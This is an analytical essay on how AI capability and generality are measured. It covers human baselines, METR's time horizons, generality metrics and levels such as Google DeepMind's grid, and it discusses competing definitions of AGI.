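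Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR's results depend on an "exceedingly small, biased sample" of its peers. METR concedes that top engineers would be faster than the people it hired, and that most of its longer tasks have no human baseline. It replies that task lengths range over a factor of about 10,000, so moderate errors in the human times hardly affect the estimated *rate* of progress. That seems right about the rate, but it doesn't show whether a system is par-human on a particular four-hour task, because a better engineer might do the task in two hours, and someone who already knew the code might need less.

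Motivation is another difficulty. Participants in the ARC-AGI-2 study received $115–150 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each task they solved. Because time was limited, the best way to earn more was to abandon a hard puzzle and look for an easier one. The next version of the benchmark uses interactive environments. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports 2,893 attempts by 486 members of the public, and the median unsuccessful attempt lasted 5.9 minutes. Some of those people couldn't have solved the environment, and others might have managed it with another hour and a reason to continue, but the score doesn't distinguish between them.

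Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose recruiting a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and giving them the same instructions, answer format and tools as the AI. This is a good baseline for ordinary adults, although it leaves out those with less schooling. It would be a poor baseline for experts, because if one adult in 10,000 has a skill, a random sample of 1,000 has only a roughly 10% chance of including anyone who has it. Burnell and colleagues therefore warn that even a score in the sample's 99th percentile wouldn't establish that a system matches the full range of human ability.

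An easier improvement is to report how the human baseline was measured. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and how their test differed from the AI's. It asks developers without a human baseline to explain why they have none. Reporting these details doesn't make up for a small sample, but it lets readers see what "human level" referred to.

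### Success half the time, or four times in five

A system may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, accounts for this by including the success rate in its definition. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task that a system has a 50% chance of completing, where length is the time a human expert takes. AI agents usually finish the same tasks several times faster.

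To find the horizon, METR first estimates how long people take on each task. It then runs the AI on the tasks, usually six times each, and fits a curve that gives the chance of success for each human time. The point where the curve crosses 50% is the 50% horizon, and the point where it crosses 80% is the 80% horizon. If H is the 50% horizon, t the human time and p the chance of success, the curve has the form

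p / (1 − p) = (H / t)ᵇ

where b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

On METR's original task suite, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Tasks must therefore be almost eleven times shorter for the model's success rate to rise from 50% to 80%.

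Putting those two numbers into the formula gives b ≈ 0.58, which means that success declines very gradually as tasks get longer, with no sharp cutoff. The curve implies a 71% chance of success on one-hour tasks and 43% on eight-hour tasks. The longest task users can give the model therefore depends on the success rate they need, from about half an hour at 80% to an afternoon at 50%.

A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length can be reliable on some of them and consistently fail others. METR found that on tasks of roughly an hour and a half to three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The model is more useful than its average suggests if users can learn to recognise the tasks it always completes, but otherwise they have to check everything.

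Some work requires a success rate far above 80%. METR's note mentions tasks that aren't worth automating below 98%. The curve for Opus 4.5 gives it a 98% horizon of about 22 seconds, but that estimate is unreliable. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths, almost all of them free of faults. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect system would seem to have no 99% horizon.

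The 80% figure should also be treated with caution. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so its upper and lower parts can't move separately. A model that gets better at very long tasks can flatten the whole curve, which lowers its estimated 80% horizon. METR calls the 80% horizon "kind of an afterthought" in its note. Other estimates find a smaller gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on the method, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. *BRIDGE* (2026), which estimates human task times from the performance of models, puts the frontier at about two hours for 50% and 40 minutes for 80%, a factor of three. Requiring higher reliability clearly shortens the horizon, but the factor of eleven for Opus 4.5 may be partly due to the shape of the curve.

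The comparison is also uneven because METR averages the times of only successful human attempts, which leaves out human failures. It might be fairer to ask how often a skilled person who starts a five-hour task finishes it correctly, but we can't work that out from the human times alone.

The figures for Opus 4.5 are out of date, and they were very uncertain from the start, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or longer. Even the larger suite was soon too easy for the next generation of models. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

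METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). On one of these tasks, METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and on another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A system can therefore have a time horizon of many hours on automatically scored software tasks and still perform below human level on work that requires judgement.

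### Time, tools and money

Whether an AI outperforms people can depend on the time limit. In the FrontierMath competition, o4-mini took about 5–20 minutes per problem, while participants who answered a survey spent an average of 40 minutes on their favourite problem. Epoch AI thought people would have done substantially better with more time, and pointed to research on machine-learning tasks in which AI performance levelled off while people kept improving. A system could therefore be superhuman with a ten-minute limit but sub-human with a week. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) notes that the time horizon doesn't count the AI's own working time.

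Tools raise a similar problem. The FrontierMath teams could search the internet and write code but couldn't use generative AI. If they could have, the test would have compared an AI with people assisted by one. Burnell and colleagues would test the AI together with its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts fit together and users get the whole system anyway. They acknowledge that, awkwardly, a model then seems to become more intelligent when somebody gives it better software, much as a person would with a calculator.

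A system can also match people but cost too much to be practical. ARC Prize's launch table put the cost of human test-takers at $17 per task, mostly because of the attendance fee. An early version of OpenAI's o3 cost $200 per task, and its estimated score was 4%. METR has since proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI achieve the same improvement. The AI achieves more than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Their horizons ranged from zero to about $3,300. The trial covered only one task, and its estimate of human costs was very uncertain, but it shows that a system can be par-human on a small budget without being so on a large one.

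### Should a definition of AGI exclude most humans?

The LessWrong writer who proposed the term "weak ASI" thinks that many definitions of AGI set the required ability far too high. If an AGI must be able to do anything that any human can do, it must match Einstein at physics, and so needs abilities that almost nobody has. Critics who use this definition can still call AGI a human-level milestone, and conclude that the human level is far away because current systems fall short of genius. But ordinary people, who are the standard example of general intelligence, would fail the definition too, so it must describe something other than general intelligence.

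*Taboo “human-level intelligence”* recommends dropping the phrase, partly because nobody is best at everything. In the comments, one reader takes “human-level” to mean the level of the median or mean person, and another takes it to mean anything from the 10th to the 100th percentile of human ability.

One argument for an expert standard, made by a commenter on the "weak ASI" post, is that all the interesting things humanity does are done by people who can do what most can't. Warnings about AGI concerned machines with those abilities, so calling a mediocre system AGI would mislead anyone who had read the warnings. The original poster answered that the best-known warnings, including Bostrom's, were about superintelligence. That is fair about Bostrom, but under Gubrud's original definition, AGI could take over human work in planning battles and running mines, which an average adult can't do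 without training.

*Human ≠ AGI* accepts the exclusion and extends it to all humans. It defines a true AGI as able to learn anything that any other agent can learn, and gives examples of things people can't learn. One comes from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who imagines a device that randomly rearranges the nerve fibres from a person's eye to the brain. He argues that even an infant's brain would never learn to see as well through the scrambled signal. This definition makes AGI and superintelligence the same thing. It is consistent, but useless for a scheme that needs a level between weak general AI and superintelligence.

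For a single task, the skilled adult is probably the best compromise between the median adult and the best in the world. In surgery, for example, the median adult is too low a standard, having never performed an operation, and the world's best surgeon is too high. The skilled adult is a less suitable standard for many tasks combined, because a system that matched the typical surgeon, translator, engineer and every other kind of worker would be only ordinary in each occupation, yet no living person could do all of them.

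The average-adult standard has the same problem in a milder form. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, and one of the profiles they describe is a system that scores above the human median on all ten. Most people would fall short of that profile, although it sounds like a description of someone slightly above average. If the ten scores were independent, only one person in 1,024 would fit it, and if they were perfectly correlated, half would. Real abilities are imperfectly correlated, so the share is below half. With independent scores, the threshold for each faculty would have to drop to about the 7th percentile before half of all people could pass all ten.

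## One task field or general tasks: where narrow ends and general begins

With a human baseline we can judge how well a system does one task. To decide whether the system is narrow or general, we also need a list of tasks, and the verdict can change with the list. Generality is the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given performance. If T is again the set of general tasks, and r(t) is the system's score on a task divided by the human score, then

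G(θ) = (number of tasks in T with r(t) ≥ θ) / (number of tasks in T)

where θ is the performance we require. At θ = 1, G is the share of general tasks on which the system is par-human or better.

Suppose a system scores 0.4 on every task. Its generality is 100% at a threshold of θ = 0.2, but zero at θ = 1. The system is a weak general AI, yet setting θ = 1 would imply that it has no breadth. To count weak general AI as general, we therefore have to measure range with θ well below 1. Scoring above this lower threshold is roughly what it means to say that a system can "attempt" a task.

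The denominator is harder to settle, because "produce text" could count as one task or as thousands, from limericks to legal contracts. DeepMind's Gato, a single network that plays games, controls robots and writes text, shows how much the total depends on how tasks are divided. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) reports that Gato was trained on 604 distinct tasks. These appear to be 596 control tasks, such as games and robot movements, plus eight collections of text and images. DM Lab, a set of navigation and vision problems in simulated 3D spaces, accounts for 254 of the tasks, while MassiveText, a huge collection of English web pages, books, news articles and code, accounts for one.

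The count of 604 tasks fairly describes Gato's training data, but it's a poor measure of how general Gato is. A system that could do everything in DM Lab and nothing else would cover 42% of the list, while one that could only write, but could write anything found in books, newspapers and computer programs, would cover 0.2%. If we count each environment or collection once, the list has 24 entries and each of those systems covers 4% of it.

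### The method, the network or the product

Even with an agreed list, people can disagree about a system because they are classifying different things. One example is MuZero, a DeepMind algorithm that learns to play games by planning ahead. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess), but its developers had to supply the rules. MuZero, introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), removed that requirement. It learns to predict the immediate reward of a move, which move to play next and how well the game will turn out, and uses those predictions to search through imagined sequences of moves. It matched AlphaZero at all three board games and set a new record on a collection of 57 Atari video games.

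Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero afresh for each game, so it was not the single network that Ban described as having mastered more than 50 games. Ban himself added that, as far as he knew, it still needed retraining for each. They also adjusted the method between board games and Atari, running 800 simulations per search in the former and 50 in the latter, and measuring prediction errors differently. The method did not cover games with hidden information, such as poker.

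OpenAI's GPT-2, a language model from 2019, is harder to classify as narrow or general. Its one task is to continue a text, but by doing so it can produce poems, scripts and much else. Ban pointed out that computers can represent almost any data as text, so in theory a text generator could do anything on a computer, including composing music and playing chess. He conceded that GPT-2 couldn't actually play chess. A system's output format limits what it can do, but the ability to output any text, which a typewriter also has, is no evidence that a system can produce the right text for a given task.

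Gato's claim to breadth is about one trained network. Its developers turned words, image patches, button presses and the forces on a robot's joints into tokens, the numbered units that language models process. They then trained a network with about 1.2 billion parameters to predict the next token, which could be a word or a button press depending on the context. In the control tests, Reed and colleagues by default first showed the network part of a successful demonstration, so the results measure how well it performs when given an example of what to do.

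| System | What the method covers | What one trained network covers |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | three board games | one of them |
| MuZero | three board games and 57 Atari games | one of them |
| GPT-2 | any text | many kinds of text, with very uneven quality |
| Gato | anything its developers can turn into tokens | 604 tasks, by their count |

On more than 450 tasks, Gato scored at least halfway from random play to an expert's score, but the "experts" were specialised programs. The clearest comparison with people is in Atari, where Gato trained on 79 games and reached the average human score or better on 23. This mixed record in one field doesn't support Ban's later remark that Gato did many of its 604 tasks at a human level. "Narrow" is still the wrong word for a network that can both stack blocks and caption photographs. "Weak general AI" fits better, though most of what people do or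 can learn to do isn't on Gato's list of tasks.

Generality can also be judged by the product. Someone could combine all 60 MuZero networks into one product that plays 60 games, with a menu for choosing among them, but none of the networks would be more general than before. Loukides and Lorica made a similar objection to a car full of chatbots, and some forecasting questions about AGI require a unified system so that such bundles don't count. The product still matters most to a customer, while the method matters to someone asking what developers could build next, and the network to someone asking whether skills are shared. MuZero can be called both general and narrow, provided each speaker says whether they mean the method, the network or the product.

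### Artificial expert intelligence

MuZero and GPT-2 persuaded Ban that the usual vocabulary had no name for a system that does several related things. Around 2018 somebody had suggested "artificial expert intelligence" to him, and he adopted it for AI that is general within a cluster of tasks but not beyond it. A human expert, similarly, knows a few connected areas in depth without being a polymath. He disliked the alternative name "proto-AGI" because it suggests that developers need only add computing power and more tasks to get the real thing, whereas he thought the difference was architectural. (He also warned readers that he was no AI expert and that the whole idea might be wrong.)

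His two examples, MuZero and GPT-2, fit the category in different ways. A single trained GPT-2 network is general within its cluster, whereas MuZero is general only as a method, since each trained network plays one game. The clusters also differ greatly in size. An artificial expert intelligence for board games is modest, but if the cluster is everything that a computer can store as text, it includes most office work, and many people would call an AI that was general within it AGI. Adding a category between narrow and general AI therefore creates two vague borders in place of one.

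One could make the borders less vague by defining a cluster through learning, along the lines of Ban's cake-and-brownies test. Let n(b) be the amount of practice a system needs to learn task b from scratch, and n(b | a) the amount it needs if it already knows task a. The share of practice it saves is

saving = 1 − n(b | a) / n(b)

If a system needs a million practice games to learn chess from scratch but only 200,000 when it already knows shogi, it needs 80% fewer games, and it makes sense to put chess and shogi in one cluster for that system. If it needs a million either way, there is no reduction. Clusters therefore depend on how a system learns, and two games that look alike to us might be unrelated for a particular network.

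Such a measure would apply to the experiment in *RoboCat* (2023). RoboCat is a robot-control agent whose developers trained it on 240 tasks with Gato's procedure and then on 13 more, using 100 to 1,000 human demonstrations for each of a set of real-world tasks. It could also practise a new task and generate data for its next round of training. Learning from a few hundred demonstrations suggests that the earlier tasks helped, but it is evidence of transfer only if a network without that earlier training would need many more. RoboCat also fits Ban's category fairly well, since it works with several robot arms and well over two hundred objects, but all its tasks involve manipulating objects.

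### The AGI fallacy

Ban wanted the middle category partly to expose a forecasting error he called the "AGI fallacy". The error is to reason that because a feat seems to require AGI, and AGI is fifty years away, the feat must be fifty years away too. At the time, he believed most experts expected AGI in 2045 at the earliest.

His example was a five-minute video of a photorealistic person talking. A system has to generate the person, the movements, the words and the voice, and keep all of it coherent throughout. It might only need to be good at a few related kinds of generation, even though the task seems to require understanding people. Someone who worries about fake videos will treat the problem as distant if they think it requires AGI, but will start to prepare if they think the technology could arrive in five years.

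The flaw is the claim that the feat requires AGI. If it did, the feat couldn't come before AGI, though it could come later. But people have often been wrong about which feats require AGI, as they were about chess, which Deep Blue mastered without being AGI. The same claim leads to a second mistake when the feat happens, because people who still believe it will announce that AGI has arrived.

Some feats may still require AGI. Running a company for ten years, through lawsuits, recessions and new products, perhaps requires abilities about as broad as a person's. Ban's point is a reason for forecasters to list the abilities a feat requires and ask whether a system with only those abilities could manage it, but it isn't a reason to predict an earlier date.

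### General capability and general function

In early 2026 Ban divided generality into capability and function. A system has general *capability* if it can do many different kinds of tasks. It has general *function* if it can also keep learning, develop abilities that its training didn't cover, and carry on when something unexpected happens. In his view ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini had general capability but narrow function, so they were still artificial expert intelligence. He put Gato in the same group, though he considered it closer to AGI than most frontier models and wrote that it had no true successor. (RoboCat followed Gato's training procedure, but only for robots.) The first AGIs would have both kinds of generality. People might call them weak AGI, and they wouldn't need to be sapient, which he had required of strong general AI in 2017.

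Ban illustrated the difference between narrow and general AI with a robot arm that picks widgets off a conveyor belt. When a widget falls and rolls under a table, a scripted robot keeps grabbing at the air. A better one notices that something is wrong and perhaps calls a worker. A robot with general function works out where the widget went, fetches it and resumes. He argued that supermarkets still employ clerks for much the same reason. Scanners and conveyor belts do the routine work, and clerks deal with problems such as a crushed tomato, a missing barcode or an angry customer.

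He expects the change to be abrupt, as when liquid helium is cooled until it becomes a superfluid and flows without friction. In this analogy, a system has friction as long as a person has to step in for the odd cases, whether it automates 20% of tasks or 80%. On this account, an AGI should be able to handle 100% of the tasks in 100% of jobs.

Some of this can be measured. A tester could give a system routine work, introduce problems that are new to it, and record the share from which it recovers without help. The comparison with helium would look wrong if that share rose gradually from one model to the next, but Ban would have a good case if it jumped from 60% to nearly 100%.

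No finite test can establish that a system meets the 100% requirement. A system that fails on 1% of surprises has about a 5% chance of handling 300 in a row, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. People don't meet the requirement either. The clerk sometimes calls the manager, and no clerk could take over every other job in the economy. A fairer test would give people the same surprises and compare the recovery rates. General function would then be par-human performance on tasks that involve recovering and learning, which the set of general tasks already includes. It would need a separate score, because a system could do badly on those tasks and well on all the others, but it would be a matter of degree like any other ability.

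Ban's evidence for the friction was weaker than his widget example. He wrote that he had not yet seen a coding program that could work in any language and fix its mistakes without a person pointing them out. But METR had by then measured agents that finished some several-hour software tasks by themselves, which would be hard to do without correcting a few errors.

### Levels of breadth

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, uses six levels of generality in place of a single border between narrow and general AI.

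| Level | What the system can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| G.0 | no task in any domain | none |
| G.1 | master one task, without transfer even to close relatives | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | master a set of closely related tasks | a Waymo self-driving car |
| G.3 | work successfully in several domains that need different cognitive abilities | ChatGPT-3.5; Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
| G.4 | work successfully in most human cognitive domains | none |
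| G.5 | do every human cognitive task | none |

G.2 is close to Ban's artificial expert intelligence, and the Waymo car is a clearer example of it than either of Ban's own examples. The car has to navigate, avoid obstacles and obey traffic rules, which are separate tasks within one job. G.3 ranges from two or three domains to just under half of human cognition, which is wide enough to include both ChatGPT-3.5 and a later model that can operate a computer. To say that a system has reached G.4, someone has to divide human cognition into domains and count them, which raises the same problem as Gato's 604 tasks.

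The levels also require mastery or success. A system that attempts every domain and does badly in all of them has the range of G.5 but the achievements of G.0, so weak general AI has no obvious place on the scale. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do make clear, however, that they classify an agent as deployed, which is the product in the terms used for MuZero. They note that tools, memory or a new setting can change an agent's profile, and they ask when such changes turn it into a different agent.

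### Ten abilities instead of a list of tasks

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) counts abilities rather than tasks. It defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It scores systems on ten broad abilities, each weighted 10%, derived from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from a century of test results. A system that passes all the tests scores 100%.

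| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

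The website of Hendrycks and colleagues still showed these two scores in August 2026, so the 57% describes a 2025 model that newer models have since overtaken.

Capping the score for each ability is better than averaging ratios, because skill at arithmetic can't make up for being unable to see. The calculator that got an implausibly high average ratio could score at most 2% for arithmetic and 1% for quick calculation here.

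A total score still doesn't show how performance varies across abilities. A system could reach 57% by being middling at everything or by being perfect at some abilities and useless at others. GPT-5 was nearer the second case. It earned full marks on two of the ten abilities, at least half marks on five, and some marks on nine. Its generality is therefore 20%, 50% or 90%, depending on the threshold.

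GPT-5's total score also depends on how the abilities are weighted. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted for 20% each, and the other seven abilities shared the remaining 40% equally, it would score 74%. If those three counted for 5% each, it would score about 49%. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weightings would be reasonable. They also warn that a system could score 90% overall with zero for memory storage, a kind of amnesia that would severely limit what it could do. They recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total.

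The zeros for memory storage come closest to measuring what Ban called narrow function. The tests check whether a system remembers a person it met yesterday, or can apply a formatting standard that its users agreed on earlier in the week. GPT-5 also scored zero for "adaptation", in which the test-taker has to infer an unstated card-sorting rule from feedback on whether each attempt was right. Hendrycks and colleagues think developers hide such gaps by relying on other strengths. Developers put a whole codebase into the model's working memory because it can't learn the codebase permanently, or connect the model to a search engine because its own recall is unreliable. Hendrycks and colleagues say this creates a brittle "illusion of general capability".

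The word "illusion" doesn't seem to fit every case. We would still say that a doctor who relies on good notes knows her patients. If software reliably stores and retrieves the right notes, the product can remember even though the network can't. The objection is stronger where the workaround fails, and Hendrycks and colleagues argue that long contexts fail on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated experience.

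Their standard for people is demanding as well. A score of 100% represents someone who has mastered every tested ability, which they distinguish from merely having a college degree. Many graduates would score lower. The tests also leave out physical skills, so Gato's ability to stack blocks would not count toward its score.

### Are people general?

All of these schemes use human abilities to decide what counts as general. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, think that this is a mistake. Their argument, with LeCun among the co-authors, has six steps:

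1. People call human intelligence general because an educated adult can do many kinds of things, or because some human can specialise in any given task. Both claims define generality by what humans do and then discover that humans have it.
2. Evolution fitted us for survival in the physical world. We find walking easy and chess hard, although chess is computationally much easier. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human player ever, but ordinary programs beat him, so he is good at chess only by human standards. Other animals can echolocate, which we do badly.
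3. Human intelligence is therefore specialised, and a definition of AGI that is based on it isn't a definition of anything general.
4. A definition that covered every computable task would be general, but no system could satisfy it. Finite resources spread over infinitely many tasks leave almost nothing for each.
5. When resources are limited, a specialist outperforms a generalist. AlphaFold predicts protein structures so well because its designers aimed at that problem alone, and an AI that also had to fold laundry would probably do worse.
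6. Researchers should therefore aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to exceed humans at anything they can do and can also learn useful tasks that they can't. Its measure is how fast it acquires new skills.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected to the claim that humans aren't general. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, they replied that people who make this claim confuse general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could in principle learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has enough of those, so we can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems, and that we feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots. I think Goldfeder and colleagues have the better argument, because what a brain could learn with unlimited memory is a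 poor guide to what people can learn with the memory they have.

But "general" can mean as broad as people rather than universal, just as "tall" can mean tall for a person. The circularity in step 1 is then harmless. Using the human range as the standard makes people general by definition, which would mislead only if someone inferred that people can do everything. Carlsen's losses to computers show that people are worse than machines at chess, but not that people's abilities are narrow, since he can also cook, argue and learn a language.

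Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the objection that they are only arguing about a word. They answer that the word matters when it names the goal of a whole field, because researchers who regard humans as general may settle for imitating them. This is reasonable advice about goals, but it doesn't count against using the human range to sort systems, since researchers can aim beyond human abilities and still use them as a measure.

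Gato offers some support for the case for specialists. A version that Reed and colleagues trained only on Atari beat human scores on 44 games, while the generalist matched or beat them on 23, although they thought a larger network or a different training method might close the gap. Yet Goldfeder and colleagues allow that a generalist could match a specialist if it contained specialised parts and sent each task to the right one. That system would be general when seen from outside. They also grant that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure, as many human tasks do. RoboCat's developers relied on this when they trained it on hundreds of tasks so that it would need fewer demonstrations to learn the next one, so breadth may be one way to make a system adaptable.

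Their own target also has the problem of deciding which tasks to list. "Any task humans can do" again relies on the human range, and tasks outside that range must have "utility", which they don't define. They reject checklists of skills as endless, but a tester measuring how fast a system learns new tasks still has to choose the tasks.

Learning speed can be measured by clock time or by the amount of experience used, and the two can give very different results. A version of MuZero that its developers had tuned to need less data trained for 12 hours on each Atari game and reached a median of about seven times the human score across the games. In that time it used 200 million frames per game, which is about 39 days of nonstop play at the console's 60 frames a second. A person who needed that much practice would seem a very slow learner.

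## Google DeepMind's grid of performance and generality

The par-human reading divides performance at a single point, so a system just above par gets the same label as one that beats every living expert. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024), usually known as "Levels of AGI", has the same two columns, narrow and general, but divides performance into six levels and sets percentiles for most of them. Its eight authors first released it in November 2023 and revised it in September 2025. One of them, Shane Legg, had suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" to Goertzel some twenty years earlier.

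They started from nine existing accounts of AGI or something close to it. These included the Turing test, Searle's strong AI and a proposal by the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman that a machine should turn $100,000 into $1 million within a few months. From these they drew six principles for a good definition:

1. What counts is what a system can do, not how it does it. An AGI needn't think as people do or be conscious, and scientists have no agreed way of detecting consciousness in a machine anyway.
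2. A definition needs both generality and performance. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had argued in 2023 that the leading chatbots were already AGI because they could do so many things. Morris and colleagues reply that a chatbot whose code and mathematics aren't reliably correct isn't good enough yet.
3. The tasks are cognitive and metacognitive, not physical. Metacognitive tasks involve managing one's own thinking, such as learning a new skill or noticing when to ask for help.
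4. Potential is enough. A system that can do a job counts even if laws or public opinion keep it out of the job.
5. Test tasks should resemble things people value in real life, even when those are hard to score automatically.
6. AGI should be a series of levels, like the levels engineers use for self-driving cars, and not one finishing line.

### From emerging to superhuman

| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
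|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | no threshold | calculator software; compilers | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU and other simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson; chatbots at short essays and simple code | none |
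| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | the writing checker Grammarly; the image generator DALL-E 2 | none |
| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5: Superhuman | better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, the chess program Stockfish | none; this cell is artificial superintelligence |

The chatbots in the table date from about 2023, and Morris and colleagues call all the placements approximate. They later renamed level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional", so older articles use the old name.

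Because the grid has several levels, rival definitions of AGI can describe different stages. Morris and colleagues place Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition at level 1. Legg's own definition, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can, is at level 2. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which fits level 4 better.

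In September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, responded to the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by announcing that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought so too. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither statement came with a definition or a test. If they had named a level on DeepMind's grid, listeners would at least have known whether they meant a system as good as the median skilled adult or one in the top 1%.

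The percentiles compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill. For English writing, that means adults who are literate and fluent in English. This choice, one side of the dispute over reference groups, makes the same level easier to reach on some tasks than on others. Suppose a share s of all adults has a skill, and everyone without it does worse than everyone with it. A system at percentile p among the skilled is then at percentile

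1 − s(1 − p)

among all adults. If 90% of adults have the skill, a system at the 50th percentile of the skilled does better than 55% of all adults. If only 1% have it, the same "Competent" system does better than 99.5%.

Morris and colleagues don't always compare systems with the right group of people. They rate DALL-E 2 as Expert (level 3) because its images are better than most people can draw. But most people can't draw well, and level 3 requires the 90th percentile of adults who can. DALL-E 2 sometimes drew hands with the wrong number of fingers, and it might not have reached the median among working illustrators.

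They add that DALL-E 2 may be only Competent in practice, because most users can't write the prompts that get the best out of it. That fits awkwardly with their fourth principle, because if potential is enough, users' lack of skill shouldn't lower the rating. It should lower the rating if tests are meant to resemble real use. Publishing two ratings, one with a skilled operator and one with an ordinary user, could resolve this.

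### How many tasks are "most"?

A general system's level is the minimum performance it reaches on *most* tasks. A Competent AGI must match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, though it may be Expert or even Superhuman on some. Morris and colleagues judged the chatbots of 2023 Competent at short essays and simple code but only Emerging at most other tasks, such as mathematics, so they rated them Emerging AGI overall. They recommend that developers publish each model's full mix of levels across tasks along with the model.

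To write the rule out, let P(t) be the system's percentile among adults skilled at task t, and let p(L) be the threshold for level L, such as 0.9 for Expert. The system reaches that level if

(number of tasks in T with P(t) ≥ p(L)) / (number of tasks in T) ≥ q

where q is the share of tasks that counts as "most". Its overall rating is the highest level it reaches.

Morris and colleagues leave q open. They write of "most tasks" and of passing "the majority" of a benchmark, which suggests any share above half. But they also expect the required share to be very high, though probably not 100%. It makes sense not to require every task, because individual people also have uneven abilities and we still call them generally intelligent.

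Changing q can move a system by two levels. Suppose its percentiles on ten tasks are 99, 99, 97, 95, 92, 91, 60, 55, 52 and 20.

| Share of tasks required | Overall level |
|---|---|
| more than half | Expert, because six tasks are at 90 or above |
| 90% | Competent, because nine tasks are at 50 or above |
| all | Emerging, if the system at least matches unskilled people on the last task |

In another passage, Morris and colleagues write that to show a system is not an AGI at some level, it is enough to find tasks that people can typically do but the system can't do adequately. Taken literally, this comes close to requiring every task, because a few failures would refute a claim that holds under the majority rule. The two passages are consistent only if the failures have to be numerous or important enough, and nobody has specified how numerous or how important.

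The list of tasks is also undecided. Morris and colleagues ask whether a system should have to pass certain tasks, such as learning a new skill, however many others it passes. If the only requirement were to pass 90% of the tasks, a system that could learn nothing new might still qualify, as long as tests of learning made up less than a tenth of the list.

### Where the four categories fall on the grid

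If the comparison is with skilled adults, par-human performance begins around level 2. The categories then line up with the cells as follows.

| Cell of the grid | Par-human reading | Ban's own sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Level 0 narrow: calculator | strong narrow AI | weak narrow AI |
| Level 0 general: Mechanical Turk | not AI | not covered |
| Level 1 narrow: simple rule-based systems | weak narrow AI | weak narrow AI |
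| Level 1 general: chatbots of 2023 | weak general AI | artificial expert intelligence |
| Levels 2–5 narrow: Siri to AlphaFold | strong narrow AI | strong narrow AI if the system learns |
| Levels 2–4 general: no examples | strong general AI | strong general AI, by the "healthy human" standard |
| Level 5 general: no examples | superintelligence | superintelligence |

Each scheme classifies the calculator differently. It is better at sums than anyone, so on performance alone Morris and colleagues would have to put it at level 5, next to AlphaFold. They put it at level 0 because they don't regard it as AI. Level 0 therefore separates non-AI systems from AI and doesn't rank performance. One could decide first whether a system is AI, and then use the other five levels to measure its performance.

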